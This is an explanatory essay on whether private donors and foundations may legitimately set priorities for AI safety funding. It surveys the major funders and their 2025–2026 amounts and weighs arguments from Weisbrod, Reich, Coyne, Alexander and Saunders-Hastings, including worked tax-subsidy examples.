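# Is it legitimate for private donors to set priorities for AI safety and other public goods?

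## Who pays for AI safety work, and what the question of legitimacy asks

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable future ones, from causing serious harm. The companies that build these systems do some of this work. Most of the money for the rest comes from a few private donors and foundations, which choose what to fund although nobody elected them. Critics attacked John D. Rockefeller's foundation on the same grounds more than a century ago, and much of the dispute about AI safety donors continues that older dispute about philanthropy.

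In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, committed $160m to Resolution, a nonprofit that had existed for about a month. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026) put the sum at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It plans to have AI systems do part of the theoretical research, with larger teams and more computing power than universities or small nonprofits usually have. The base grant is $108m, and the other $52m depends on hiring and computing needs. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient is the only funder at the start, and the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

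Resolution might have found smaller sums elsewhere, but an alignment group of this size, working in this way, could go ahead because one funder, Coefficient, agreed to pay for it. Nobody outside Coefficient and its donors had to approve. The question of legitimacy is whether they had the right to make that decision.

### What the question asks

A lower risk of AI disaster is a public good, which means it benefits people whether or not they paid for it. If Resolution finds and publishes a dependable way to align AI systems, someone who never donated gains as much safety as Moskovitz does. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because everyone can wait for somebody else to pay. Governments can get around this problem by taxing everyone, and donors do so by funding the work themselves.

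Some safety work has market value. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps its safety research inside the company because it has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". A developer has its own reasons to pay for research that makes its product reliable, but weaker reasons to pay for findings that would delay a release or mostly help its rivals. Outside money matters most for this second kind of research.

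Priority-setting means deciding which problems and approaches get money, and so which get worked on. It involves much more than choosing among applications. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of funders that the grantmaking platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026. In September Coefficient went further with *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start new AI safety organisations. The call lists initiatives Coefficient would like to see, so anyone deciding what to work on next can see where the money will be. Funding ranges from $200,000 for a first attempt to more than $200m for an organisation ready to grow.

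A foundation, such as Tuna and Moskovitz's Good Ventures, is a legal body that holds a donor's money and makes grants for purposes the donor chose. Decision-makers are accountable when other people can demand reasons from them, penalize them or remove them. Voters can in principle do all of this to a government, but they have no vote on who runs a foundation.

Legitimacy is the standing to make a decision that others should accept, which is different from deciding well. If Resolution solves alignment in 2028, Coefficient will have chosen well, but a critic can still hold that a decision of such consequence for everyone should never have rested with one couple and their staff. A parliament that wastes the same $160m on a useless research programme after a proper vote has chosen badly, but it had the standing to choose. So a donor's good record doesn't by itself answer someone who denies the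 donor's standing, and a failed grant doesn't prove that the donor lacked it. However, anyone who thinks that standing comes from doing a job better than the alternatives would has to look at results to judge legitimacy.

It is reasonable to ask whether others should "accept" a large grant, even though a grant orders nobody to do anything. People who dislike it can pay for something else, but most do not have $160m, and researchers tend to go where there are salaries. A gift of $1,000 changes nobody's plans, but when a single funder supplies half of a field's outside money, its choices about what to fund set the field's priorities.

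### Four sources of money

Governments pay for AI safety mainly through research agencies and specialised institutes. Legislatures set the budgets, and officials choose the projects, usually with expert reviewers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research that opened in July 2025 with over £15m and has since grown to £27m. Its first set of awards went to 60 projects. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. AI Forge pays for university research on interpreting, controlling and testing AI systems.

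The Alignment Project combines public and private money. Its backers include British and Canadian public bodies, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the private foundation Schmidt Sciences. Manifund also lists OpenAI and Microsoft. The partners have not published how much each contributed. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia also committed computing power with a stated value of $250m over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

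Inside the AI companies, executives decide what safety work to do, under boards that must consider shareholders. The funder totals below exclude what the companies spend on their own safety research, so they cover only part of the field. The companies have given modest amounts of cash for independent safety research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a fund of "$10 million+" in 2023 and appears to be winding it down. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, promised $5m in September 2026.

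Foundations and large donors make funding decisions in very different ways. At Coefficient Giving, professional staff investigate each grant, and a typical one now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Coefficient approved $10m for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used twelve part-time recommenders in 2026, two of them anonymous, to advise its donors. Those donors, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, from this year, Moskovitz, make the final decisions. In October 2026 they declined to pay the rest of one recommended grant after SFF objected to the recipient's public statements.

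Other funders act as intermediaries between donors and grantees. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy people on where to give and moves most of its money through recommendations. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) has a staff of about one and expects to give $40m this year.

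Small donors mostly let someone else choose what to fund. On Manifund's platform, anyone can post a project, and donors can back it directly or give to regrantors, who each have a budget to grant at their own discretion. About 167 projects received $7.05m through the platform between January and the start of November 2026. Small donors must have given much less than that, since AISTOF alone granted $2.77m through the platform in the same months. Small donors could also give to the long-standing Long-Term Future Fund, which granted $5m to $6m a year until 2024 but only $1.2m in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

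### What the private funders give

The table gives Manifund's figures for AI safety giving. Many are estimates, and the last column notes what lies behind them.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis and overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 2025 figure from public grant lists, which omit some large grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
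| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Mostly other donors' money; 2026 figure is a target since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 2026 figure is an upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Target from a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Main 2026 round only; $34m from Tallinn, $29m from Moskovitz |
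| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | First round; Tallinn and Moskovitz are among the donors |
| AISTOF | about $15m | $40m | Makes some grants through Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2026 totals unpublished |
| BlueDot Impact | almost nothing | $11m | Coefficient is one of its funders |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | €50m promised over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Projected from ten months of giving |
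| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | 2025 figure is for the Long-Term Future Fund |

The 2026 column adds up to roughly $1.85bn, more than half of it from Coefficient. The total counts some money twice, as when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot then makes its own grants, although Manifund does not think this changes the general picture. Other money is missing. Coefficient's public database does not contain the Resolution grant, the largest it has made in AI safety.

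Coefficient Giving, which uses yet another counting method, reports commitments of $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expects to pass $1bn in 2026, with $352m in August alone. These figures exclude its biosecurity grants. The 2025 figure is lower than Manifund's $409m at least partly because Manifund adds up two whole funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Commitments also exceed the money paid out so far, since a single grant often covers several years. The $68m for the research group Epoch AI is for three years, and the more than $70m for the safety laboratory Redwood Research is for two. On any of these counts, Coefficient's AI safety giving has more than doubled in each of the past two years.

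The public programmes are small by comparison. The Alignment Project's entire £27m is roughly a quarter of what Coefficient committed to Resolution. AI Forge offers one-year awards of about $1.5m, and only to American universities. These sums exclude what AISI and CAISI spend on their own staff and testing, so they do not establish that private money exceeds public money across AI safety as a whole. They do suggest that, for someone who needs $20m to start an independent research group, nearly all the plausible funders are private.

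### The money still to come

The sums in the table may soon look small as well. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which came to $112bn at the listing price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75bn at the same price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline.

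Anthropic's employees also give. Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) reports that about half of them take part in the company's donation-matching scheme, which added three shares for every one that early staff gave. The company estimates that the fund and the earlier pledges would together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Those shares would be worth some $300bn at the listing price.

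OpenAI's philanthropic money is held by a single body, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the company and has the power to appoint its board. Its tax filing valued its shares and rights to further shares at about $167bn at the end of 2025, of which $140.2bn was equity (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The holding has probably gained value since then. OpenAI put its own value at $852bn in March 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026), and 26% of that is about $220bn, not counting the share rights.

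Very little of this wealth has reached anyone yet. The Public Benefit Fund still needed stockholder approval when Anthropic announced it in October, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41m in 2025, or 0.025% of its assets, but in the eight months to early December 2026 it approved $1bn in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing.

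Even less is earmarked for AI safety. At the OpenAI Foundation, AI safety is part of "AI resilience", one of three priority programmes, and shares a budget with biological defence, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation was finalising more than $130m of resilience grants in June 2026 but had not published a list of them by 1 November. Anthropic's new fund may well spend little on safety research, which the company keeps in-house. Anthropic cites help for workers who lose out to AI as an example of what the fund is for.

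The founders and employees can give to whatever they like, and charities for global health and animal welfare are already courting them. Coefficient's own giving shows how strong the competition is. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that Coefficient and Good Ventures have committed $4.5bn to global health charities for 2026 to 2028.

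Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the value of the leading American AI firms could add at least $37bn a year in intended giving. Even 5% of that would change the field, since it would match everything in the table for 2026. The estimate depends on AI shares keeping their price. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen (2026), describes asking a handful of informed people how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One of them passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI, so a crash could hurt existing donors as well as new ones.

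People who accept these figures still disagree about what donors are entitled to do with the money. Some argue that donors may set priorities that governments do not, because the money is theirs and they can fund long, risky work that voters and markets would not support. Others object that this is undemocratic, because choices that affect everyone's safety should be made by people the public can question and remove. A third group holds that several imperfect funders with different weaknesses are safer than any single funder.

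## The case that donors may set priorities governments do not

Four arguments support the claim that donors may pay for things governments neglect. They start from different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

### Voters who want more

In *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy* (1972), the economist Burton Weisbrod argued that charities supply public goods because a government can supply only one level of each, while its citizens want different levels. The government can't fix this by taxing each person according to what they gain, because nobody knows what each person gains, and people would understate it to lower their taxes. Under majority rule, the government buys the amount the median voter wants. As many people want more than this as want less, and those who want more have a reason to pay for it themselves.

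Suppose three voters, Ann, Ben and Cara, share a public good that costs $30 a unit, and each pays $10 in tax for every unit the government buys. The table shows how much each additional unit is worth to each voter.

| Unit | Ann | Ben | Cara | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | $20 | $50 | $82 |
| 2 | $6 | $15 | $45 | $66 |
| 3 | $3 | $11 | $40 | $54 |
| 4 | $2 | $8 | $35 | $45 |
| 5 | $1 | $7 | $31 | $39 |
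| 6 | $0 | $6 | $25 | $31 |
| 7 | $0 | $4 | $20 | $24 |

Each voter wants every unit worth more than $10 to them, so Ann wants one, Ben three and Cara at least seven. Three units win the vote. Ann now pays $20 for a second and third unit that are worth $9 to her, and she can do little about it except move away or campaign for lower spending. Cara can buy more units herself. A fourth would cost her the full $30 but is worth $35 to her, so she buys it, and then a fifth. Her giving makes up part of the shortfall, but she stops before the sixth unit, which is worth only $25 to her, even though the three voters together value it at more than it costs.

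Another person, Dev, lives abroad or has not been born yet, and would gain $20 from every unit. With his gain included, the seventh unit is worth $44, well above its cost, but the government still buys only three units because Dev has no vote. If he is not yet born, he cannot pay either. Unless enough voters care about people like Dev, only a donor who cares about them will supply more.

Weisbrod's theory predicts who will give and when. It becomes a defence of donors if we add the premise that extra supply leaves nobody worse off. The argument is then that if governments predictably supply too little for minorities, foreigners and future people, people who want more may pay for it. Weisbrod also expected donors to provide public goods before governments did, since a minority will usually want something before a majority does. He offered what he called a fragment of evidence from sixteenth-century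 England, where private donors paid for schools, hospitals, bridges, docks and fire-fighting equipment when the government provided very little for civilians.

The obvious objection is that Cara gets the fourth unit only because she has money. If she were poor, she might care about it just as much, and nobody would supply it. The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings makes this objection in Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, where she doubts that governments under-represent the views of the rich.

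Gifts can also displace public spending. Cara values each of the first five units at more than $30, so she would buy all five if the government bought none. Once Ann and Ben realise this, they do best to vote the public budget down to zero. The total stays at five, and Cara pays for everything. Weisbrod recognised that supply from one sector can reduce demand for supply from another. Salamon and Toepler (2015), in *Government Nonprofit Cooperation*, argue more broadly that theories about filling gaps have obscured how much nonprofits need to work with the state to be effective.

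The premise that nobody ends up worse off fails whenever people disagree about whether the thing is good at all. A campaign to slow AI development benefits someone who fears the technology and harms someone waiting for a drug AI might discover. So Weisbrod's theory justifies donors in adding to public supply, most strongly where nearly everyone gains and many of those who gain cannot vote. Research on keeping AI systems under human control fits that description fairly well, but lobbying for a particular AI law does not, because the people the law would harm have a real complaint.

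### Freedom to give

The liberty argument rests on property rights, regardless of who benefits. In Boston Review's *The Rights of the Wealthy*, the economist Christopher Coyne argues that people may use their property as they like unless they violate someone else's rights. In his view, giving money to a foundation violates nobody's rights, and neither does buying a yacht. Donors may therefore support whatever they choose, and they owe the public no more explanation than a yacht's owner does. Coyne accepts that foundations affect other people, but he thinks all private activity does, and he regards property rights as the way to deal with those effects.

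He also doubts that voting gives the public much control over government spending. Few voters know how their representative voted on cancer research. They must choose between bundles of policies, cannot show how strongly they care about any one policy, and have little influence over the unelected officials who run the programmes. If he is right, moving money from a foundation to a government agency might give the public little more control over it.

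Donors who pay for ideas can also appeal to freedom of speech and association. Paul Brest, a law professor and former president of the Hewlett Foundation, defends foundation-funded advocacy on these grounds in Boston Review's *Policy Advocates*. With narrow exceptions, American foundations may not lobby legislators themselves, but they can fund charities that face looser limits, and they can pay for lawsuits or attempts to influence regulators. Brest considers such advocacy a major way for citizens to exercise their rights. He also says it counters corporate power, as in campaigns to reduce smoking and greenhouse gas emissions despite heavy lobbying by the industries concerned.

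Conservative foundations spent years building think tanks to promote deregulation, a cause that corporations were often already funding. Brest concedes that this added nothing to the range of views and may have narrowed it. He finds no constitutionally plausible rule that would separate this kind of advocacy from the kind he admires, and a ban on all foundation advocacy would leave civil society groups with little defence against corporate lobbying. He would therefore allow all of it, because he judges that most advocacy by large foundations currently widens debate, though he admits that this rests on "a volatile prediction". If the balance shifted, his claim that the public gains from foundation advocacy would fail, even though the speech argument would still hold.

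Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford (not the former US labour secretary Robert Reich), has the best reply to Coyne: the public pays for part of private giving. In a 2013 essay for Boston Review, he retells a story in which the financier George Soros supposedly ended an argument at his foundation by announcing, "This is my money." A junior employee answered that about half of it would otherwise have been in the Treasury. Governments give up this revenue when a donation lowers the donor's tax bill, and Reich puts the cost of that subsidy in the United States at $53.7bn in 2011.

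The subsidy is also larger for richer people. In a 2019 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Reich compares two donors who each give $1,000 to a food bank. At 2017 tax rates, the gift costs a donor in the 15% bracket $850 and one in the 39% bracket only $610. Most Americans get no subsidy because they take the standard deduction instead of listing their gifts. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, Reich writes that if Coyne really thinks setting up a foundation is like buying a car, Coyne should call for an end to the tax incentives and for sales tax on new foundations.

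Larry Kramer, then the new president of the Hewlett Foundation, objects in Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* that the tax system also favours rich individuals, for instance through low taxes on capital gains. Someone who spends a private fortune on influencing policy also has to disclose less than a foundation does. Kramer is right that Reich's worry applies well beyond foundations, but an unjustified tax break for wealth in general doesn't justify another one for giving.

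Weisbrod has a better defence of the subsidy. Cara would not buy the sixth unit alone, but suppose the government offers $9 towards it, raised by taxing each voter $3. Cara then pays $24, including her tax, for something worth $25 to her, and Ben pays $3 for something worth $6 to him. Both vote for the subsidy, and Ann loses $3. A majority can therefore have good reason to subsidise gifts that it would not fund in full. This reason applies only to gifts that benefit the majority and would not be made without help, and the same majority can withdraw the subsidy.

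The argument from liberty supports Moskovitz and Tuna's freedom to pay for Resolution's research, or for groups that argue against AI companies' lobbyists. It does not oblige the public to forgo tax revenue for either, so voters may decide whether such gifts receive a tax break.

### Long experiments

Reich criticizes foundations but also defends them. His 2013 essay proposes two roles for them in a democracy. The first is pluralism, which means supporting public goods that the majority doesn't want. The second is discovery, which he thinks is the better justification.

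The discovery argument is that foundations can test policies that governments and companies may find too risky. Citizens may agree that they want better schools, or lower carbon emissions at the least cost, without knowing which policies would achieve these goals. Finding out requires experiments, some of which will fail. An official who spends public money on a failure risks losing the next election, and a company has to show results to stay in business. A foundation with an endowment has no voters or customers to satisfy, so it can fund projects that are unlikely to succeed and slow to show results. If many foundations try different approaches, society is more likely to find one that works.

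Reich had complained that foundations answer to nobody, but here he treats this as a reason to allow them. In *Rob Reich Responds*, his reply to three historians who had reviewed his work, he explains that democracy rests partly on political equality and partly on its capacity to deal with problems as they arise. Foundations fit badly with equality because they give the rich more influence, but they can make up for it by helping a democracy solve problems.

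Foundations earn this defence only if they operate in a certain way. Reich (2016), in *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society*, first sets out why foundations might threaten democratic government and then defends "a particular mode of operation that offers redemption". In this mode, as the 2019 article describes it, a foundation should see itself as a humble servant of democratic government, not a cleverer rival. It pays for a trial, ideally one that social scientists evaluate rigorously. The project then "auditions" for public support, and if it succeeds, the state or private firms take it over.

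His model is Andrew Carnegie's libraries. Carnegie paid for the buildings on condition that the towns contributed some public money, usually 10% a year. Between 1911 and 1917 his philanthropy helped create more than 1,500 public libraries. The programme ended soon afterwards, and by then citizens valued the libraries enough to demand that their towns take over the full cost.

Reich also uses the argument to say what kind of foundation the law should permit. Experiments need capital and professional staff, so he suggests a minimum size of perhaps $10m or $50m. He thinks 100 years would be more than enough time for them, so foundations need not last forever. He would like peers to review large foundations' strategies, much as academics review one another's research. His 2018 book, *Just Giving*, argues that the proper goal of foundations is discovery, and that ordinary donors have the separate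 role of spreading out power over public goods. The book doesn't judge particular donors. When one reviewer wondered whether Jeff Bezos's space exploration or the Koch brothers' free-market research would qualify, Reich agreed that it would depend on the details of each case.

Saunders-Hastings accepts that discovery is valuable but asks why rich people should be in charge of it. She suggests that the government reduce the tax incentives for foundations and spend the added revenue on an open contest. Anyone could propose a project, and a jury or a lottery would award grants of $10m or $50m. Reich replies that public agencies such as the National Science Foundation already do something like this, and that politicians interfere with them. When he wrote, the Senate had just passed a bill to end nearly all of that agency's funding for political science. He adds that foundations cost the public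 less, since most of their money is private.

The comparison with the National Science Foundation seems weak, because its staff and expert reviewers choose what to fund, while a lottery would let neither officials nor donors choose. Reich's point about political pressure is stronger, since a legislature could still shut the lottery down after one embarrassing winner. His argument shows that foundations can be useful to a democracy, but not that only they can do this work, and he says he doesn't know whether they do enough of it to justify their subsidies.

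The argument also doesn't cover a donor who funds one fixed view for decades. If no result would persuade the donor to stop, the donor isn't running an experiment. Reich counts advocacy as discovery when it leads to new policies that citizens and officials come to approve. But paying people for forty years to reach the same conclusion is hard to describe as discovery, even if the conclusion is correct.

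Resolution's attempt to have AI systems do alignment research looks like the sort of long shot Reich wants foundations to take. But if it works, AI companies will probably be the first to adopt the method. Reich's account allows this, and no elected body would ever have to decide whether to accept the method.

### Where the money would otherwise go

In *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, compares private giving with what would realistically replace it. He argues that rich people respond to praise and blame, so criticizing their donations more than their mansions will lead them to donate less and buy more mansions. If the government taxes the money instead, it goes into the general budget and not to the donor's cause, and he argues that an extra dollar does more good, on average, in a charity's hands than in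 the government's. He concludes that attacks on big donors mainly reduce the amount of good done, with little gain for democracy.

One of Alexander's examples is Moskovitz and Tuna, who had paid to help poor defendants afford bail. A Bronx charity they supported found that 92% of suspects without such help pleaded guilty, while more than half of those given enough help to reach trial would have every charge dropped. Alexander argues that if the couple's money had been taxed, it would have gone toward the $100bn a year that American governments were spending on imprisonment, not to a more democratic version of this work. He also calculates that about 25% of billionaires' giving goes to global health and development, compared with 0.9% of the federal budget.

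He also does not think that donors have enough money to threaten anyone. He puts billionaires' giving at about $10bn a year, compared with a federal budget of $4 trillion. The ratio has barely changed since. *Are Billionaire Philanthropists Effective in Their Altruism* compares the $16bn given by the top 50 donors in 2024 with a budget of almost $7 trillion.

The claim that criticism reduces giving has the least evidence behind it. Alexander looked at 25 popular tweets about Mark Zuckerberg's $100m gift to schools in Newark, New Jersey, and found that 19 were negative. Of 25 about Bill Gates and malaria, only six were. These counts are evidence that people criticise some gifts much more than others, but not that anyone gave less as a result. If donors care what people think, criticism could push them from unpopular projects towards malaria, which Alexander would welcome.

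His comparison of charity with government is more persuasive, though he overstates it. In *Highlights From The Comments On Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019), he estimates that ending the tax deduction would cut the money available to billionaires' charities by 37%, so a charity that could have saved ten million lives would save 6.3 million. The estimate assumes that donors don't make up the difference. It also leaves out the good the government would do with the 37%, and even a wasteful government would do some. Still, very little of that money would go to global health, so anyone who cares most about saving lives has reason to worry about ending the deduction.

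Alexander had argued that one Gates can justify a hundred billionaires who waste their donations. A commenter's complaint about the Koch brothers led him to acknowledge that a few very harmful gifts could likewise outweigh many good ones. He doubts that they do but cannot rule it out. His solution is for the law to treat harmful and good gifts differently, for example by ending the tax deduction for political spending but keeping it for global health gifts. That concession brings him closer to Reich than the title of his essay suggests.

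Another commenter objected that good results do not make a procedure democratic, since people could use the same reasoning to excuse voter suppression. In his original essay, Alexander points out that Gates had a 76% approval rating when Congress had 19%. But voters can remove an unpopular Congress, and they never appointed Gates. Alexander's stronger argument is that private giving reflects voters' will if they choose tax laws that favour it. This lends some democratic backing to philanthropy in general, but not to any donor's particular priorities.

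An elected government can sometimes give that more specific consent. Critics accused Zuckerberg of commandeering Newark's schools, but Alexander replies that the elected mayor, Cory Booker, already wanted the reforms and chose to take the money, which was about 4% of the school system's budget. The British government likewise chose to accept private partners in its Alignment Project, though the grant to Resolution did not need consent from an elected government.

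Anyone who wants to tax or discourage AI safety donors should ask, as Alexander does, where the money would go instead, since very little of it would reach alignment research through the general budget. But his reassurance about size doesn't apply to AI safety, because although Coefficient's giving is tiny beside a national budget, it is far larger than the Alignment Project.

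## The objection that donor priority-setting is undemocratic

People who call Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution undemocratic disagree about what is wrong with it. Coefficient could address a complaint about secrecy by publishing more, and Congress could address one about the tax break by ending it. But some philosophers would still object to a donor who published everything and took no tax break, because they think that citizens should make certain decisions together, or that the donor never had the right to direct the money.

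### Reich's charges

Before Reich defends foundations as funders of long experiments, he lists charges against them. The first is that they answer to neither voters nor customers. People who dislike what the Gates Foundation does to American schools can't take their business elsewhere or "unelect" Bill and Melinda Gates, as he puts it in his 2019 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Grantees may notice a foundation's mistakes, but they have little reason to mention them because they hope for another grant.

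Foundations also disclose little. American law requires them to pay out 5% of their assets each year and file a tax form with some basic data. They do not have to publish a strategy, evaluate their grants or report how their trustees reach decisions, and when Reich wrote, fewer than one in ten had a website. Some of the largest voluntarily reveal much more, but Coefficient was free to leave the Resolution grant out of its public database. Donors who want more privacy can avoid the disclosure rules for foundations by giving through a limited liability company, as Mark Zuckerberg does.

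Reich's third charge is about how long a donor's influence can last. A foundation can last forever, the law protects its donor's wishes after death, and the donor's relatives and friends can serve as trustees. This matters little for Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn, who are alive and can change their minds. It may matter more for the fortunes that Anthropic's listing has created. If somebody sets up a foundation in 2027 to prevent one particular kind of AI disaster, its trustees might still have to spend money on that in 2090.

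Larry Kramer thinks Reich understands accountability too formally. Reich quoted Richard Posner, a federal judge, who called foundations "completely irresponsible". In Boston Review, Kramer points out that federal judges don't face voters either, but the Supreme Court still tends to follow public opinion. He is right that informal pressure can work. But judges face checks that foundation programme officers don't: elected politicians appoint them, they usually explain their rulings in writing, and higher courts can overrule most of them.

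Reich excuses some of this unaccountability because it lets foundations plan further ahead than politicians do. The sociologist Nicolas Duvoux objects in *Extraordinary Men* (2018) that the American government's short horizon is not natural. In his account, the government handed some of its responsibilities to private actors and organised its priorities around lower taxes, and philanthropy grew as the state lost standing. Rich donors may then be getting credit for long-term planning that government lost the capacity for partly through policies that suited the rich. This seems a fair point about schools or poverty relief, but it has less force for AI safety, because governments never had a large alignment programme to cut.

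### What the public pays when a founder gives shares

Reich's last objection is to the tax subsidy for donations. His food-bank example understates the subsidy for the richest donors, who often give shares. A donor who gives listed shares can usually deduct their full market value and never pays tax on the gain.

Suppose a founder got shares for almost nothing when her company began, and they now trade on a stock exchange and are worth $100m. In 2026, she has $600m of other income and gives the shares to her private foundation. She can deduct such gifts up to 20% of her income, or $120m, which is more than the shares are worth. Two limits that Congress passed in July 2025 reduce the benefit slightly. She can deduct only the part of the gift above 0.5% of her income, which excludes the first $3m, and each dollar deducted saves her at most 35 cents, although her top tax rate is 37%. The deduction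 therefore cuts her tax bill by 35% of $97m, or about $34m.

If she had sold the shares, she would have owed 23.8% of the gain: a 20% capital gains tax plus a 3.8% tax on investment income. Giving them away also saves her this $24m. Compared with selling the shares and keeping the money, her gift costs the public about $58m and costs her about $42m.

That result assumes her $600m is salary or is taxed like salary. Founders more often make such sums by selling other shares, and those gains are taxed at only 20%, so the deduction would save her about 19 cents per dollar. If she would otherwise have kept the $100m of shares until she died, neither she nor her heirs would ever have paid income tax on the gain so far, and only the deduction counts as a subsidy.

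| Her other income | Saved by the deduction | Tax avoided on the gain | Subsidy if she would have sold | Subsidy if she would never have sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $34m | $24m | $58m | $34m |
| Gains from selling shares | $18m | $24m | $42m | $18m |

State taxes and the federal estate tax, which the table leaves out, would usually make the subsidy larger.

Ordinary donors get a much smaller tax subsidy. From 2026, Americans who take the standard deduction can also deduct up to $1,000 a year in cash gifts, or $2,000 for a couple, which addresses part of Reich's complaint that most people get nothing. But someone in the 12% bracket saves only 12 cents per dollar given, compared with as much as 58 cents for the founder.

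The timing of the subsidy can also favour rich donors. A founder can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which she later recommends grants. She gets the deduction immediately, but federal law sets no deadline for passing the money on to working charities.

So between a fifth and three-fifths of a gift like this may be money that the public would otherwise have had, and voters have good reason to attach conditions to their share. The founder could remove that reason by giving without a deduction, but Reich thinks she would still have far more influence over public life than other citizens. He therefore treats the bias in the tax system and the power of great wealth as separate problems, and a fairer tax credit would solve only the first.

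### Control over outcomes that people share

Saunders-Hastings (2018) argues in *Plutocratic Philanthropy* that the influence of the rich can be undemocratic even when they mean well and never deal with an official. Tax reform would not solve this problem. Other theorists had worried about money corrupting formal politics, or about unfair tax incentives for giving.

Schools are the main example in Emma Saunders-Hastings's 2022 book, *Private Virtues, Public Vices*. In a podcast interview, Wisehart's *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), she describes how the Gates Foundation offered money to states applying for federal education grants if their plans matched its own priorities for reform. Nobody took a bribe, and the officials presumably wanted more money for their schools. But a rich donor's preferences shaped public policy, much as they might after a campaign donation.

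Donors can also give directly to schools. Saunders-Hastings writes that the rich don't need to corrupt the political process if they can "bypass it altogether" (quoted in Reckhow 2023, a review of *Private Virtues, Public Vices*). Parents and voters expect people they elected to make decisions about schools. If donors make those decisions instead, citizens lose some of their equal control, even if the schools improve.

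She considers control by the very rich over matters of common concern "presumptively objectionable" (quoted in *Doing Good and Doing Well*, Claremont Review of Books). The objection is only presumptive because she accepts that a gift's benefits can outweigh its harm to democracy, though she denies that they remove the harm.

Adding more donors doesn't answer this objection either. In giving circles, middle-class people pool their money and decide together where it should go. Saunders-Hastings calls these groups aristocratic because, however well their members deliberate, the people affected by their decisions have no vote. The same is true of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders. They may choose better than one donor would, but adding more recommenders wouldn't give the public any more say.

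Her argument depends on what counts as a matter of common concern. She offers only a rough guide, which is that the case for democratic control is weaker where an outcome doesn't significantly affect people who didn't choose it. Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University who reviewed her book in 2023, asks for a more precise standard. Without one, he argues, a defender of donors could say that Americans have already settled the matter by declining to vote for a larger state. Alexander makes a similar argument when he treats voters' acceptance of the tax break as support for private giving.

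Saunders-Hastings replies that nobody can draw the line between private and public matters before the public has argued about it. The name on a gallery may be a private matter, but the Sackler name became a public one when people connected it with the opioid epidemic. Communities that object to a donor's role in their schools or hospitals have raised a public question, and a national election on dozens of other subjects doesn't settle it. This is a good reply to Alexander, though it leaves more doubt about technical subjects that most people have never heard of. By her rough guide, AI safety is still plainly a common concern, because an AI disaster would harm people who had no part in causing it.

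Her second objection is that giving can be paternalistic. By her definition, a donor acts paternalistically by trying to influence or get around people's choices in a way that expresses the judgment that the donor would choose better for them than they would themselves. This doesn't require force. One of her examples is a scholarship for students who agree to avoid alcohol, obey a curfew and have no guests in their rooms. The students can refuse it and are no worse off for the offer, but the donor has still told them that they can't judge such things for themselves.

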